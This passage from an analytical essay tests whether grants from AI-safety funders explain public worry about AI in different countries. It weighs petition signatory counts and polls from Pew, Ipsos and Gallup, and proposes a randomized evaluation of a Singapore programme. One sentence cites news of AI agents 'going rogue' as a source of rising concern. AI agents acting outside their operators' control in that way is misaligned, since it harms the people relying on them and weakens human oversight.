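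The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists show how strongly invitations affect counts of signatories by country. The share of signatories working in mainland China rose from 21 per cent at Ditchley to 54 per cent at the next meeting, in Beijing, but Chinese scientists' concern probably did not grow that much in five months.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is harder to compare with the 2023 statement because it invited the general public to sign and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A researcher who wants more money for safety but opposes a ban could have signed in 2023 and declined in 2025 without becoming any less concerned.

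Both organisations depend on donors worried about AI, and grants help build the networks through which they find signatories. A country that received more grants would therefore probably have more signatories even if the grants had persuaded nobody, so signatory counts are a poor test of the money-first account.

### Whether concern is higher where the grants were larger

At first glance, general worry about AI seems higher in countries that received more funding. The United States and Britain received most of the grants and are among the most worried countries, while India and South Korea received very little and are less worried on Pew's measure. David Sacks made a similar comparison when he cited Chinese polls to criticize Open Philanthropy.

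The pattern weakens when other countries are included. Concern in Italy matched that in the United States in Pew's 2025 survey, and 65 per cent of New Zealanders told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, more than in Britain. Neither Italy nor New Zealand is among the main recipients of the money. In 2019, people in Latin America were slightly more likely than North Americans to expect AI to do mostly harm, and in 2021 more than half of people in Eastern Africa expected the same. Longtermist funding for AI safety is unlikely to explain opinion in either region.

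Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Cave that the cluster of attitudes in Western countries is "pretty unique", and that people there tend to think AI might be good for them but is less likely to be good for their country. Governments may contribute to the difference. Husan Chahal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, said many Asian governments present AI first as a tool for economic development, though this does not mean they ignore catastrophic risks.

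Awareness of AI matters too. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* points out that India came 34th of the 37 countries in Pew's 2026 survey for the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI. In the United States, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2026, as awareness grew. If awareness increases worry, worry in India should rise as AI spreads, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that India saw the sharpest rise in nervousness about AI. Open Philanthropy's only known AI grant to an Indian institution was tiny, so news and daily use are much better explanations than its funding. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, suggested to Cave that concern in Singapore was growing with the news of AI agents going rogue.

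South Koreans agreed more than Britons or Americans with the sentence calling the prevention of extinction a priority, even though South Korea had hardly any local movement at the time. This is enough to reject the claim that a public needs foreign grants before it will hold that view. Grants may still raise concern, because agreement in South Korea might have been higher with more of them.

Three Asian countries are too few for a more ambitious analysis. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so even if Japan, Singapore and South Korea had ranked in the same order by grants and by concern, there would be a one in six probability of that happening by chance. With five countries, the probability would be one in 120. But even a perfect match would not prove that the grants caused the concern, because these countries differ in many other ways.

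National polls are also unsuitable for detecting the effects of most of these grants. AI Safety Tokyo, which had no grants, had drawn about 100 people into its discussions by its third year. If Deltapoll had picked 1,137 Japanese adults at random from roughly 100 million, the chance of including even one of those people would have been about one in a thousand. The chance would be the same for a funded group of that size. A poll could detect such a group's effect only if its members persuaded journalists, teachers or politicians, who then persuaded millions of others.

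Programmes that turn people away could provide a better test. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, for example, has far more applicants than places. If it chose at random among equally qualified applicants and asked all of them about extinction before the programme and a year later, any difference between the answers of those it accepted and those it rejected would be the effect of the programme.
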